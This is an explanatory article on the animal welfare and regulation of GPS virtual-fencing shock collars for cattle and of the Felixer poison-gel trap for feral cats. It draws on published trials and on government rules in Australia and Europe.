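Animals get used to a scarer because nothing follows the noise. With a virtual fence, an animal that ignores the warning sound gets an electric pulse from its collar. A cow may wear the collar for months, so the farmer needs her to learn what the sound means and keep obeying it. The Norwegian maker Nofence has sold more than 200,000 of these collars, according to AgTechNavigator's *Nofence pushes back on welfare concerns as it tops 200,000 collars* (2026).

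### From the warning to the pulse

The collar finds its position by satellite and compares it with a boundary that the farmer has drawn on a phone or computer. Fisher and Cornish (2022), in *Independent scientific literature review on animal welfare considerations for virtual fencing*, give the settings of a collar from a 2018 cattle trial. With those settings, an encounter runs roughly like this:

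1. The cow reaches the boundary, and the collar plays a tone at 58 decibels for 2.5 seconds.
2. If she stops or turns away, she gets no pulse.
3. If she keeps walking, she gets a pulse lasting one second.
4. If she still doesn't turn, the collar repeats the tone and the pulse up to a fixed limit, then shuts off.

A cow that has crossed the virtual boundary can walk back without a tone or a pulse, and the collar then resets. An electric fence would shock her again as she returned, as the UK Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare implications of using virtual fencing systems* (2022) points out.

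The number of pulses an animal can receive before the device shuts off varies. In one 2022 cattle trial the device stopped after three pulses, and in most studies that reported a limit it stopped after about five. Fisher and Cornish found no specific evidence behind the choice of limit. The Animal Welfare Committee learned that some commercial devices allow as many as 20 pulses in ten minutes during training, which would let a confused animal receive one every 30 seconds. A limit per crossing is not enough by itself, because a cow that crosses ten times a day could still get 30 pulses under a limit of three.

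### How strong the pulse is

Makers often treat their settings as trade secrets. When the committee asked, only one provider published its figures, which were a warning of 82 decibels and the pulse energies below. Wahlund's Swedish presentation *Virtuella stängsel* gives the same energies and compares them with the maximum normally allowed for an electric fence.

| Device | Energy | Duration | Voltage | Reported by |
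|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle collar | 0.2 J | 1 s | Not given | Animal Welfare Committee |
| Cattle collar | 0.2 J | 0.5 s | Up to 1,500 V | Wahlund |
| Cattle collar in a 2022 trial | 0.2 J | 1 s | 3,000 V | Fisher and Cornish |
| Sheep and goat collar | 0.1 J | 0.5 s | Not given | Animal Welfare Committee |
| Electric fence, maximum | 5 J | Far shorter, about once a second | 7,000 V | Wahlund |

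The cattle collar's pulse has a twenty-fifth of the energy of the strongest shock a fence may give. The gap is smaller in most fields, because long wires, poor earthing and wet weeds all weaken a fence's shock. Energy is also an incomplete guide to pain, because a fence delivers its shock in a tiny fraction of a second, while a collar spreads less energy over half a second or more and is already touching the skin. The collar's pulse is probably milder than a good fence's shock, but nobody has shown that cattle feel it as 25 times milder.

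Current may be a better guide to what the animal feels, but the published figures for it are a mess. Fisher and Cornish estimate current by dividing average power by voltage. For the 2022 trial this gives

I = P / V = 0.2 W / 3,000 V ≈ 0.07 milliamps

For another cattle study, which reported 120 milliwatts at 3 volts, the same calculation gives 40 milliamps, nearly 600 times as much. In a 1986 experiment that gave cows ten-second shocks, the researchers stopped at 10 or 12.5 milliamps because the cows reacted so severely. Fisher and Cornish conclude that collars stay below harmful currents. They may be right, but an average is a poor measure of a pulse whose current comes in brief peaks, and the 3 volts may not be the voltage at the skin. A regulator who wants to limit pulse strength should ask for the measured waveform, which the Animal Welfare Committee wants makers to publish along with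 the energy, voltage and duration.

### Why a warning changes what the pulse does

The same pulse can cause one animal more suffering than another, depending on whether the animal can predict it and prevent it, which researchers call predictability and controllability. An animal that can tell when the pulse is coming doesn't have to be afraid the rest of the time. If it can also prevent the pulse by turning round, it has some control over what happens to it. A cow can do neither on her first day in a collar, because the tone means nothing to her yet. She has to learn that the tone comes before a pulse and that turning round prevents it, and the collar has to work that way every time.

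One experiment with sheep supports this. Trained sheep that could predict and avoid the pulse did not have significantly higher cortisol, a stress hormone, than sheep that heard only the sounds.

RSPCA Australia's *What are virtual fencing and virtual herding* reports that cattle generally learn to respond to the sound alone after one to six pulses, or within hours to days, but that individuals vary a lot. In one study, each animal's average during training was between 1 and 6.5 pulses a day, though the animals may not have felt all of them. The Animal Welfare Committee says training takes five to seven days or more.

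Nofence's own data, from over 20 million grazing days, show that more than 96% of encounters end at the warning sound, without a pulse. Whether the other 4% matters depends on how the pulses are distributed among the animals. On a typical day, two or three animals in a herd receive 30–50% of the warnings. Suppose a herd of 50 cows gets 500 warnings a day, 4% of them lead to a pulse, and three cows account for 40% of both. Those three get nearly three pulses each per day, while the others each get about one every four days. The herd average would be a low 0.4 pulses per cow per day whether or not the pulses were spread evenly.

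In the best-known comparison with an ordinary fence, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, kept beef cattle behind either a virtual fence or electric tape for four weeks and measured traces of stress hormones in their dung. The levels fell over time in both groups and did not differ between them. The virtually fenced cattle spent less time lying down, which RSPCA Australia takes as a possible sign that they were less relaxed, but other small studies found no difference in lying time. Research in Sweden and Switzerland has also been reassuring. *Sweden and Denmark will soon legalise virtual fencing* (Min, 2025) quotes Lotten Wahlund as saying that the Swedish cattle had no higher cortisol and no more behavioural signs of stress than cattle behind traditional electric fences.

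The main contrary result came from dairy cows whose virtual boundary was moved repeatedly to give them fresh grass. After more than three days, they grazed less, moved less and had more cortisol in their milk than cows behind a physical electric fence. The study fell within a normal training period, so the difference might have faded later. There is good evidence that a fixed virtual fence is about as stressful as electric tape over a few weeks. Evidence on moving boundaries is much more limited, and there is no good data on cattle that wear the collars for years.

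### Herding

Collars can also move a herd, for example from the field to the milking shed. Dairy Australia's *Virtual fencing and herding option now available to all dairy farmers* (2026) says this reduces lameness because the cows walk at a steady pace. That is plausible, since workers on quad bikes tend to hurry the stragglers, which makes lameness more likely.

But herding is harder for cows to understand than a virtual fence. In one study, 70% of the electric pulses during training came during herding, although the cows presumably spent far less time being herded than contained. A virtual fence requires one response to one sound. To be herded, the cows had to move when they felt a vibration, use a sound to work out which way to go, and keep responding until they arrived.

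When a boundary comes up from behind, a cow that has learned to turn round at the tone turns to face it, walks into it and gets a pulse. The Animal Welfare Committee warns that cattle may then turn round repeatedly, and says that training for moving boundaries may take two to four weeks. It is also concerned that a cow standing still could get a tone and then a pulse without having done anything, with no clear way to escape the next pulse. Using pulses to drive a cow forward in this way is effectively goading.

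A farmer can move cows more gently by opening the boundary in front and letting them walk through when they notice, with a rear boundary that follows the last cow but never catches up. The committee recommends that a boundary close in only on ground that every animal has left. It also watched video of a system that uses a vibration followed by directional sounds, and considers this approach promising.

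### Drifting positions, lost signals, hunger and slow learners

Satellite positions can drift by a couple of metres, and by more under trees or on slopes. A boundary can therefore shift over a cow that is lying down, giving her a tone and perhaps a pulse that she did nothing to cause and cannot predict. Umstätter, Rufener and colleagues (2025) note that the collars may work less well on mountain pastures, which are among the places where farmers most want them.

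The warning zone has to be deep enough to absorb this error and still give the animal time to turn. Its minimum depth is roughly

d = v × t + e

where v is the animal's speed, t is the length of the warning and e is the position error. A cow walking at 1 metre a second, with a 2.5-second warning and a 2-metre error, needs 4.5 metres. If she is running at 5 metres a second, she needs 14.5. A collar with a fixed 5-metre zone could give the running cow barely half a second's notice. Some collars allow for speed and direction, and all of them should.

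The same calculation limits how narrow a paddock can be. In a corridor 9 metres wide, the two warning zones meet in the middle, so a walking cow can't get away from the sound. The Animal Welfare Committee asks makers to block corridors narrower than the satellite positioning error, but corridors need to be much wider than that. The committee also advises farmers to keep water and shade well away from the virtual boundary. A designer could go further and have the collar withhold the pulse when its motion sensor shows that the animal is at rest.

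When a collar loses its mobile signal, it keeps enforcing the boundary it has stored, but the farmer can no longer track the animals or release them remotely. A flood that knocks out the phone masts could therefore trap a herd. One system offers a short-range Bluetooth link as a partial workaround, but someone has to get close to use it. Alternatively, the collar could switch itself off after a set time without contact. That is safe in a field with a physical fence, but dangerous on open land beside a main road, where the committee says farmers should not rely on virtual fences at all.

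Cattle are more willing to cross the boundary despite a pulse when the grass inside has run out and there is more on the other side. A cow will also cross to reach a calf that has wandered off. The collar does not distinguish either case from disobedience. If pulses increase across the whole herd, the farmer should check the feed and water before assuming that the cattle need more training.

An animal that gets far more pulses than the rest may be deaf, or a dominant cow may be pushing her over the boundary. She may also know that a pulse follows the warning sound and accept it to reach the grass. The committee saw unpublished research suggesting that animals which test the boundary gain more weight. The log looks the same in all these cases, so somebody has to go and look. If the animal consistently fails to respond, the committee says the farmer should move her behind another kind of fence.

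### The New South Wales rules

New South Wales legalised the collars for cattle on 12 December 2025, according to NSW DPIRD's *Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Amendment (Virtual Fencing) Regulation*. The state's general ban on causing unnecessary pain still applies. The fullest official account of the conditions is the NSW Government's *Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Regulation (Virtual Fencing) Amendment 2025*. They come partly from the regulation and partly from a welfare guide that it adopts:

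- **Animals.** Farmers may use the collars only on beef and dairy cattle, and only to contain or herd them.
- **Warning first.** The collar must give a sound or vibration before any pulse, and its algorithm must let cattle learn quickly to connect the two.
- **No button.** Users can move the boundary, but no device may let them give an animal a pulse, or even a warning, directly.
- **Pre-set limits.** Pulses stop at a programmed threshold and may not start again until someone has assessed why the animal did not respond. Farmers should stop using the collar on an animal that fails to learn.
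- **A trained user on the property.** The supplier must train the user, who must be on the same property as the cattle when the device is activated.
- **Monitoring.** The user must be satisfied that someone will monitor the device who can switch it off or remove it if it malfunctions or distresses the animal.
- **A real fence outside.** Virtual fences may divide a property but may not replace its perimeter, except where neighbours agree in writing. Nobody may use them for biosecurity.
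- **Whole herds only.** The collars may drive an entire herd but may not separate animals from it.
- **Records.** Farmers must record which animal wears which device, and suppliers should keep welfare data for at least three years.
- **Review.** The government will evaluate the changes after two years.

The government presents the perimeter rule as a public safety measure, but it also benefits the cattle because it allows a faulty collar to switch off. A New South Wales system may pause when it loses its connection or detects an abnormal position, and the cattle will still be inside a fence.

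The rules are weakest on numerical limits. The state says the pulses are less than a tenth as strong as an electric fence's, but its summary of the rules does not include how many pulses a cow may get before the collar must stop. The user needs to be on the property only when the device is activated, so a farmer could switch the collars on in the morning and drive to town, provided someone was monitoring them.

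### Why the farmer may not press the button

Here lawmakers allowed only the algorithm to deliver the pulse, although people usually ask for more human control over machines that can hurt someone. Dutch ministers explained their reasons for a similar choice when they drafted a ban on electric goads, the hand-held prods that handlers use to move cattle and pigs.

EU law limits the use of electric goads during transport and slaughter. Handlers may use them only on adult cattle and pigs that refuse to move and have room to do so. They may shock only the muscles of the hindquarters, for at most a second at a time, and may not repeat the shock if the animal doesn't respond. According to the Dutch government's *Dekret zum Verbot der Verwendung von elektrischen Viehtreibern in der Tierhaltung* (2025), inspectors and undercover footage showed people breaking these rules. Handlers in a hurry used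 the goads too much, sometimes on the head or nose, and others overused them out of habit. The decree exempts GPS herding collars from its ban as long as the animal can always predict and avoid the shock (Staatsblad, 2025).

A collar can follow rules like these far more reliably than a tired person in a hurry. It cannot give a pulse longer than one second, and it stops at the limit however the cow behaves. Consistency also helps the cow to learn. If someone loses patience and sometimes gives a pulse without the tone, she can no longer rely on silence to mean that she is safe.

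The argument depends on how simple the decision is. A collar can measure, within satellite error, whether a cow has crossed a line after a warning, but not whether she is stuck in a bog or trying to reach her calf. New South Wales has a sensible rule for this, which bars people from starting a pulse but requires someone who can stop the device.

A user can still misuse the system by moving the boundary on the map. The Animal Welfare Committee knew of no livestock system that let a user deliver a shock on purpose, "other than by moving a fenceline to an animal". Banning a manual shock button therefore does little unless the software also prevents users from dragging a boundary across a resting herd. The maker has even more power because it sets the limits. Nofence says it can update the shut-off rules or sensitivity thresholds on every collar over the air. It presents this as a way to add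 safeguards quickly, but an update could also weaken them.

### Approving the product instead

Victoria checks the collars before anyone can sell them. Under Agriculture Victoria's *Guidance notes for electronic collar system approval applications*, a maker must show that its pulse is the minimum needed in strength, duration and frequency, and that it stays below any maximum the minister has published. The maker can ask for a different maximum, and the minister must consider the animals' welfare. The system must also cut off excessive pulses, prevent anyone from giving a pulse directly, and alert the user when an animal is immobile or not responding properly. An approval lasts up to three years. Cattle must be at least six months old to wear the collars. Agriculture Victoria's *Virtual fencing for livestock* says collars on sheep, goats and other livestock are legal only in licensed research.

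The maker pays about A$6,500 in fees for approval and must assemble the evidence. This spares the farmer from having to judge whether an algorithm supports "rapid associative learning", the phrase in the New South Wales rules. In Victoria, makers must also tell the state within 30 days about any change, including a software change, that they reasonably believe would affect the welfare assessment. This is better than the Colorado wolf permits, which don't cover software, but a bad update could still run for weeks before officials hear of it.

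Approval can also restrict the market. Victoria approved its first product, made by the New Zealand company Halter, in February 2026, as the Premier of Victoria announced in *First Virtual Fencing Product Approved For Use* (2026). Western Australia also permits only one brand. A regulator can keep the market open by approving any product that passes the same published test. PGA's *Virtual Fencing Information Paper* (2026), from a Western Australian graziers' association, argues for Halter's system and cites government-commissioned reviews in New Zealand and Norway. Those reviews found that animal welfare can be similar under virtual and electric fencing when farmers and manufacturers follow certain protocols.

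Australian officials tried to make state rules more consistent by writing a national welfare guide. They last revised it in March 2026 and declared the project complete in June. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Virtual fencing technology* describes the guide as a point-in-time reference that states may use as they see fit, and nobody is working on it further. Queensland and Tasmania have no specific restrictions on virtual fencing, while the Australian Capital Territory does not permit its commercial use.

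The UK has detailed advice on livestock collars but no specific law. In its opinion on the collars, the Animal Welfare Committee asks makers to set a maximum strength, number and duration of pulses that users can lower but not raise. It advises against using collars on calves under six months old and on lambs or kids under four months, and says an approvals process may become necessary. RSPCA Assured, a private British farm certification scheme, has already banned dairy farms from using the collars in place of physical fences.

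Switzerland has been stricter. Agroscope, the government's agricultural research centre, tested a virtual fence and found that cows learned quickly, with no lasting harm to their welfare. But die grüne's *Junge Kühe erfolgreich anmelken* (2024) reported that the collars remained illegal on welfare grounds. Sweden had a similar ban from 2018, but from 1 January 2026 Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i djurskyddsförordningen* (2025) exempts outdoor virtual fences for cattle and sheep from the country's ban on electric shocks. Ordinary electric fences had long been exempt. Allowing them while banning collars is hard to defend if the collar's pulse is weaker and comes with a warning, unless the collar has some drawback that a wire lacks.

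### Whether a milder shock is good enough

RSPCA Australia has several concerns about virtual fencing. Cattle can't see a virtual boundary or walk away from the collar, as they can with a fence wire. Cattle have reacted to the pulses by running, jumping, throwing their heads and twitching all over, though other researchers saw no running or head shaking. In one study, sheep avoided the electrical stimulus more strongly than they avoided a barking dog. The charity also asks why farmers should adopt a new technology based on shocks when using them goes against good practice in animal training.

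RSPCA Australia's *Policy B7 Virtual fencing collars* (2026) asks for extensive research, built-in safeguards, mandatory standards and properly funded enforcement, but not a complete ban. Until the research shows that the risk is minimal, the RSPCA opposes using the collars for active herding, on cows with calves at foot, or on any species other than cattle. The two sides disagree most about active herding, which New South Wales allows. That use also has the weakest evidence, so the RSPCA has the better case on it for now.

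Nofence replies that for cattle a sound is often a clearer boundary than a thin wire, that the collar switches itself off and alerts the farmer if something goes wrong, and that farmers can check every pulse in an app. This log is an advantage over ordinary electric fences, which don't record which cow they shocked or how often, but it protects cows only if someone reads it. The RSPCA wants makers to report welfare effects as a condition of sale.

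David Grumett and Andy Butterworth raise a more basic objection in their ethical critique *Electric Shock Control of Farmed Animals*. Both sat on the working group that wrote the UK committee's opinion, which cites the critique for its ethical test. Under this test, an aversive stimulus, one that an animal will act to avoid, must bring a clear welfare benefit that a non-aversive method could not realistically deliver. Saving the farmer labour does not count as such a benefit. The collar also does not pass simply by being no worse than electric tape, because the tape has to pass the same test.

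The studies that reassured regulators mostly compared virtual fences with electric ones, so they cannot show whether cattle would be better off behind plain wire or a hedge. A dairy farm with good hedges would struggle to pass the test, unless moving the boundary every day gave the cows noticeably better grazing. The case for virtual fences is stronger in wetland, on rocky ground or in dense scrub, where, as Wahlund points out, nobody can build a physical fence. Cattle there might gain space, varied food and a way out of a flood.

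Even then, the animals that receive the pulses may not be the ones that benefit. The Animal Welfare Committee notes that slow learners receive more pulses, and that some of the improvement in the pasture will benefit only later generations of the herd. It wants researchers to look for ways to train livestock without shocks, and farmers to phase out the shocks rapidly if those methods prove reliable. The Dutch explanatory notes describe herding collars that may already provide part of such a method. The collars give a signal with pleasant associations when the animal is going the right way, and use the warning sound and the pulse only when it is not.

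## Allowing a machine to kill

Killing an animal cannot be undone, so the rules for a machine that kills must settle in advance whether it will strike the right animal, how the animal will die, and who makes the decision. The Felixer, an Australian device that squirts poison onto feral cats, is the best first case because researchers have run it in deserts, forests and mountains and published its errors.

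### How the Felixer picks a target

Feral cats are hard to poison because they would rather hunt than eat bait. The Felixer, a solar-powered box that stands beside a track or fence, relies on their grooming instead. It squirts a passing cat with a gel containing 8 milligrams of sodium fluoroacetate (1080), which the cat swallows when it licks itself clean. The device then resets itself. It holds 20 cartridges, but the national regulator normally allows only 10 at a time, according to the Australian guidance page *Feral cat management tool*.

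Older models recognise a cat by its shape and walk, using four laser rangefinders. Robley, Woodford and colleagues (2022), in *Factors affecting the use of feral cat control tools*, give the dimensions. The device fires only if the animal meets all of these conditions:

- Its body breaks two activation beams at once, 230 millimetres above the ground, which requires a body more than about 250 millimetres long.
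- It stays below a blocking beam at 460 millimetres.
- Its belly clears the ground by more than 60 millimetres, so that only its legs interrupt a lower blocking beam.
- It moves at a cat's speed and at a suitable angle to the device.

A mouse runs under the activation beams, and an adult person breaks the upper blocking beam. The software takes 150 milliseconds to classify the animal and less than 40 to trigger the shot. The gel flies at 60 metres a second, fast enough to hit a cat walking at 5 kilometres an hour up to 4 metres away.

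Users choose how strict these tests are. Conservative mode is the strictest, standard mode is looser, and some trials used an even looser "aggressive" setting. The newest model in the trials, 3.2, adds a camera and image-recognition software to the lasers.

### Wrong firings in the Strzelecki Desert

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes the longest trial, which ran for 30 months in Sturt National Park, in the far north-west of New South Wales. Up to nine units logged 17,425 detections of animals and objects. Cats passed 1,144 times, and the devices fired on 292 of those occasions. They also fired at one of four passing foxes, which are legitimate targets. They did not fire during 2,389 passes by vehicles or 273 by people, though 273 is a small sample for a lethal machine.

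The devices fired wrongly 11 times, hitting eight red kangaroos, a euro (another kind of kangaroo), a greater bilby and a tumbleweed rolling past in a dust storm. The kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours, which put their bodies across both activation beams. Bilbies are threatened marsupials, and the project was killing cats partly to protect them.

Counting everything except cats and foxes, there were about 16,280 non-target passes. The devices correctly held fire on 99.93% of them, which is their target specificity. But 11 of the 304 firings were wrong, or 3.6%. Both figures are correct. To get from one to the other, divide the wrong firings by all the firings:

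wrong share = N(1 − S) / [N(1 − S) + C × f]

N is the number of non-target passes, S is the specificity, C is the number of passes by cats and foxes, and f is the share of those at which the device fires. In the desert, the device fired on 11 non-target passes [N(1 − S)] and 293 passes by cats and foxes [C × f]. The error rate was tiny, but non-targets still made up about 4% of firings because their passes outnumbered those of cats and foxes by 14 to 1 and the device did not fire on three-quarters of the cat and fox passes.

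The proportion of firings that are mistakes also grows as the machine reduces the number of target animals. If the number of cats fell to a tenth and nothing else changed, there would be 11 mistaken firings and only 29 correct ones, so 27% would be wrong. Something like this happened inside Thipa, a fenced reserve of 2,000 hectares that one cat entered in 2022 and another in 2023. Over the two deployments against them, the devices fired at one bilby in nearly 1,900 passes by non-target animals, a specificity of 99.95%. They fired only one other time, at the first cat.

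The 99.93% figure is also inflated because most of the passes were easy to classify. Small rodents, vehicles, and events with no obvious animal, such as windblown debris, made up about 70% of the non-target total. For red kangaroos alone, the error rate was 0.67%, about ten times the overall rate of 0.07%.

*Feral cat management tool* tells users to run the device for at least two weeks in photo-only mode, which records what it would have shot, and not to load poison if it misidentifies more than 0.5% of off-target animals. The desert devices pass this test easily if mice and cars are counted, but fail if the regulator looks at red kangaroos separately. A better rule would apply the limit to each vulnerable species and also limit the share of firings that are wrong.

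John Read, a co-author of the paper, founded Thylation, which makes the Felixer, and is the company's unpaid chief executive and a shareholder. Katherine Moseby, another co-author, holds shares through another company. Pedler and colleagues state that neither helped collect or analyse the Felixer data. The government trials in Victoria and Western Australia are a useful check.

### Strict, loose and AI-assisted targeting

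The Felixer, a cat control device, can look safe or dangerous depending on its mode and on which animals live nearby. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in photo-only mode, mostly in Tasmania. *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest* (Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from Western Australia.

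| Trial | Mode | Cat passes targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strzelecki Desert | Conservative | 20–23% | 0.41% of kangaroo passes |
| Strzelecki Desert | Standard | 40–43% | 2.25% of kangaroo passes |
| Strzelecki Desert | AI | 44% | None in 601 nights |
| Western Australia | Conservative | 31% | 0.02% of detections |
| Western Australia | Standard | 42% | 0.7% of detections |
| Victoria | Conservative | 44% | 24% of hare passes, 1.2% of other non-target passes |
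| Tasmania | Mostly aggressive | 48% | 23% of Tasmanian devil passes, 12% of wombat passes |

In the desert, standard mode doubled the chance of firing at a passing cat and increased the chance of firing at a passing kangaroo more than fivefold. Where cats and kangaroos pass equally often, that raises the share of shots mistakenly fired at kangaroos from about 2% to 5%.

Conservative mode is usually the better choice, because a cat that the device ignores tonight may well come back. If the device has a 21% chance of firing on each pass, the chance that it fires at least once in n passes is 1 − 0.79ⁿ, which reaches 81% after seven passes and 91% after ten. This calculation assumes that passes are independent, which is not true for some cats. The first cat in Thipa got past the sensors six times, perhaps because it was small, and its tracks showed that it had also walked around the devices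 several times.

The AI model had the best record, with the highest firing rate at cats and no wrong firings. But it ran for only 601 nights. At the older models' error rate, we would expect between one and two wrong firings in that many nights, so having none could easily be luck.

### Why a result from the desert does not travel

Robley and colleagues ran the device in photo-only mode at four sites in Victoria. It would have fired 88 times, and 52 of those shots (59%) would have been wrong. Hares, which are about the size and shape of a cat, accounted for 47. The other five were three superb lyrebirds, a wallaby and a wombat, and uneven ground in front of the sensors may explain some of those five errors. Specificity was still 92%.

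The Victorian report mistakenly lists the error rate without the hares as 0.12%. Its own counts, 5 errors in 417 passes, give 1.2%. The mistake matters to a regulator because it puts the rate below the 0.5% limit when it is actually well above it.

Results from Tasmania show how hard it is to guess which species are at risk. The researchers thought that quolls, spotted marsupial carnivores similar to cats in size and shape, were likely to be at high risk. The device targeted spotted-tailed quolls in one of 507 passes and eastern quolls in none of 154, probably because quolls have short legs and tend to bound past with their feet together. Tasmanian devils, which are endangered, walk more like cats, and the device targeted them in 23% of 528 passes.

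In Western Australia's jarrah forest, by contrast, the device misidentified none of 868 numbats or 503 chuditch, a western species of quoll. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports an earlier trial in a fenced paddock in South Australia, where the device fired at cats 33 times in six weeks and at none of 1,024 other animals and objects.

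The anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith, who has followed rangers using Felixers, reports in *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025) that machines designed for the desert fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs after people took them to places such as Kangaroo Island and the Queensland rainforest. The account gives no counts, so an error rate can't be calculated from it. But it shows that a trial in which the machine spared bilbies is little evidence that it will spare lambs. These firings led the maker to add the AI camera, which rangers then had to train for each new setting, often leaving the device in camera-only mode for months. One national parks employee complained that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm."

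### Whether a wrong shot kills

A misidentified animal may survive, either because it doesn't lick the gel off or because it tolerates 1080, as many Australian animals do. Toxicologists measure tolerance by the median lethal dose, the amount per kilogram of body weight that kills half the animals that receive it. Dividing the 8 milligrams of 1080 in a cartridge by the median lethal dose gives the body weight at which a full cartridge dose would kill about half the animals that swallowed it.

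| Species | Share of passes targeted | Weight at which one cartridge kills half |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 6.7% of 45 | 28 kg |
| Common wombat | 12% of 25 | 5.3 kg |
| Tasmanian devil | 23% of 528 | 1.9 kg |
| Red kangaroo | 0.67% of 1,191 | 2.5 kg |
| Greater bilby | 0.6% of 164 | 0.7 kg |

The first three rows use doses from Rickards and colleagues, and the last two follow from figures in Pedler and colleagues. It would take ten or more cartridges to kill an adult red kangaroo, but one could kill a young eastern grey or a small adult. Among devils, the young that have just left their mothers are most at risk. It would take between 7 and 238 doses to kill an animal of the species that the device misidentified in the jarrah forest.

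Pedler and colleagues think the animals hit in the desert are unlikely to have come to harm. This is convincing for the kangaroos. The bilby's safety margin is smaller, because one and a half cartridges hold the median lethal dose for an average adult, and some animals die from less. Hares may have no such margin, since people commonly use 1080 to kill rabbits.

### Pets

The Felixer cannot tell a pet cat from a feral one unless the pet wears a Bluetooth tag, which deactivates the device. The tag protects a pet only if its owner has heard about the machine, fits the tag and keeps it powered. The device treats any cat without a signal as feral, and nobody can reverse that default because feral cats don't wear tags.

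*Feral cat management tool* warns that older units may also endanger small dogs and puppies. Agriculture Victoria's *Directions for the Use of 1080 and PAPP Pest Animal Bait Products* (2024) states that 1080 has no known antidote and that dogs can die from eating a poisoned carcass.

New South Wales relies on warnings. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* (2022) requires users to give 72 hours' notice to every landholder whose boundary lies within a kilometre of the site, and to repeat the notice every six months. The notice must advise people to keep pets away. Users must also put up signs at the entrances and every five kilometres along public roads that pass the site. Warnings work better for dogs, which people can tie up, than for cats that come and go through a window. The desert researchers also found the carcasses of cats that they believed had travelled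 up to 1,300 metres after being poisoned, so a cat shot near the edge of a site could die on a property whose owner never got a notice.

Victoria relies more on distance. Dempster, in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*, reports that senior public land managers can apply for a permit to use the device on specified Crown land, and that the state expects them to use it mainly in remote areas. Distance is the stronger safeguard for pets because it doesn't depend on the owner doing anything.

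### How the cats die

Pedler and colleagues put satellite collars on cats and recorded nine firings at them, six of which were fatal. Of the other three, one failed because of a mechanical fault and one because of a software fault, and nobody identified the cause of the third. The software fault delayed the shot by 60 milliseconds, long enough for a walking cat to move about 8 centimetres.

The researchers had usable timings for four of the six deaths. Those cats stopped moving 1.5 to 7 hours after the shot, with an average of 3.4 hours. All six died 230 to 700 metres from the device. Three had no visible gel on their fur, and the researchers confirmed the cause of death by finding poison in the stomach and liver.

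Some firings frightened cats without poisoning them. In 18 cases, staff had not loaded enough cartridges, so the device fired with a loud bang but released no gel. One collared cat that this happened to never appeared in front of a Felixer again during nine months of tracking, although it lived close to several. Another survived three firings in 2022 and died only after a fourth in May 2024. Firing an empty device can therefore make a cat harder to kill later by any method that uses the same box.

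The best-known benchmark for killing traps is the Agreement on International Humane Trapping Standards, which the European Union, Canada and Russia negotiated in the 1990s for animals trapped mainly for fur. It allows 45 seconds for a stoat to become unconscious and insensible, 120 seconds for martens and sables, and 300 seconds for the other species it lists, including lynx and bobcats. A trap must be tested on at least 12 animals, and at least 80% of them must become unconscious and insensible within the limit and stay that way until they die. The agreement does not cover feral cats or poisons, and Australia is not a party to it.

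Even the fastest collared cat took 18 times as long to stop moving as the 300 seconds allowed for a bobcat in the trap test. But the two times have different start and end points. Trap timing starts when the trap strikes and injures the animal. Felixer timing starts when the gel lands, before the cat has licked any of it off, so the cat may feel well for part of that time. Trap assessors check the animal's reflexes to determine when it loses consciousness, while a collar records only when the cat stops moving. The cat may still be conscious and suffering at that point, or it may have lost consciousness earlier and kept convulsing.

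The 1.5 to 7 hours shows that a cat could suffer for hours, which a good killing trap rules out. It doesn't show how long the cat does suffer, or prove that the Felixer would fail a test like the one for traps. Researchers could estimate the length of the suffering more closely by fitting cats with collars that record movement many times a second and by filming some of the deaths. Vets could then estimate when the symptoms began and when the cat lost consciousness. A regulator could reasonably ask for this before approving wider use.

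### The dispute over 1080

The poison 1080 stops cells from turning food into energy, so the heart and brain eventually fail. Poisoned carnivores may vomit, become agitated, cry out and have fits. People who consider 1080 acceptably humane point out that animals show no symptoms at first, and argue that they are probably unconscious by the time the fits begin. Critics, including RSPCA Australia, reply that animals may be awake and distressed before the fits and perhaps between them.

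The two sides mostly agree about what an observer would see, but disagree about what the animal feels and how much of the time it feels it. On the humaneness matrix, hours of mild suffering before unconsciousness score D and hours of extreme suffering score G, so the dispute is almost entirely about how severe the suffering is.

Official approval of the Felixer does not establish that the cats it kills die humanely. The national pesticides regulator, the APVMA, registered the device in late 2022, according to Pedler and colleagues, or in February 2023, according to Dempster. The APVMA's *Sodium Fluoroacetate Final Review Report and Regulatory Decision* considered whether continued use of the poison was likely to have an "unintended effect" that harms animals or the environment. A cat's death is the intended effect, so that criterion does not cover it.

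PAPP, another poison, might be kinder than 1080. It stops red blood cells from carrying oxygen, much as carbon monoxide does. ACTA's *FOXECUTE PAPP Fox Bait* states that a fox typically dies within one to two hours of eating the bait, compared with about four and a half hours for 1080. ACTA sells the PAPP bait, so its claim that the method is very humane needs independent support, but a shorter death is an advantage if the symptoms are no worse. PAPP also has an antidote, which a vet must inject within about an hour.

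Native animals' tolerance of 1080 is part of what makes the Felixer safe when it shoots one by mistake. Robley and colleagues reported that Victoria still needed data on whether dingoes and spotted-tailed quolls might swallow PAPP. A poison that is better for the cat could be worse for a quoll, so a regulator has to decide on the poison and the permitted error rate together.

### Poison or a bullet

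A machine that poisons cats should also have to do better than the alternatives. In the desert, a professional shooter with a thermal scope and a drone cost A$299 per cat in one five-night campaign and A$571 in another, when there were fewer cats. The Felixers cost a similar amount, A$274 and A$597 per cat in two separate months, but those figures count every cat the device fired at. If only two-thirds of those cats died, as among the collared ones, the cost per death rises to about A$411 and A$896.

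If shooting and the Felixer cost about the same, shooting would be the more humane choice, because a good shot to the head kills at once. But shooters also wound some animals, and the Felixer works every night of the year in any weather and may reach cats that have learned to avoid people with spotlights. Pedler and colleagues add that the costs of the two methods are hard to separate because both were used on the same cats at the same time.

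Over a year of the desert trial, cameras recorded 19 cat detections per 100 nights in the area with Felixers and 46 in the untreated area next to it. The researchers compared only one area of each kind, and a fence partly enclosed the treated one, so the devices may not account for the whole difference. In the South Australian paddock, where no new cats could get in, 20 devices killed nearly two-thirds of the cats in six weeks.

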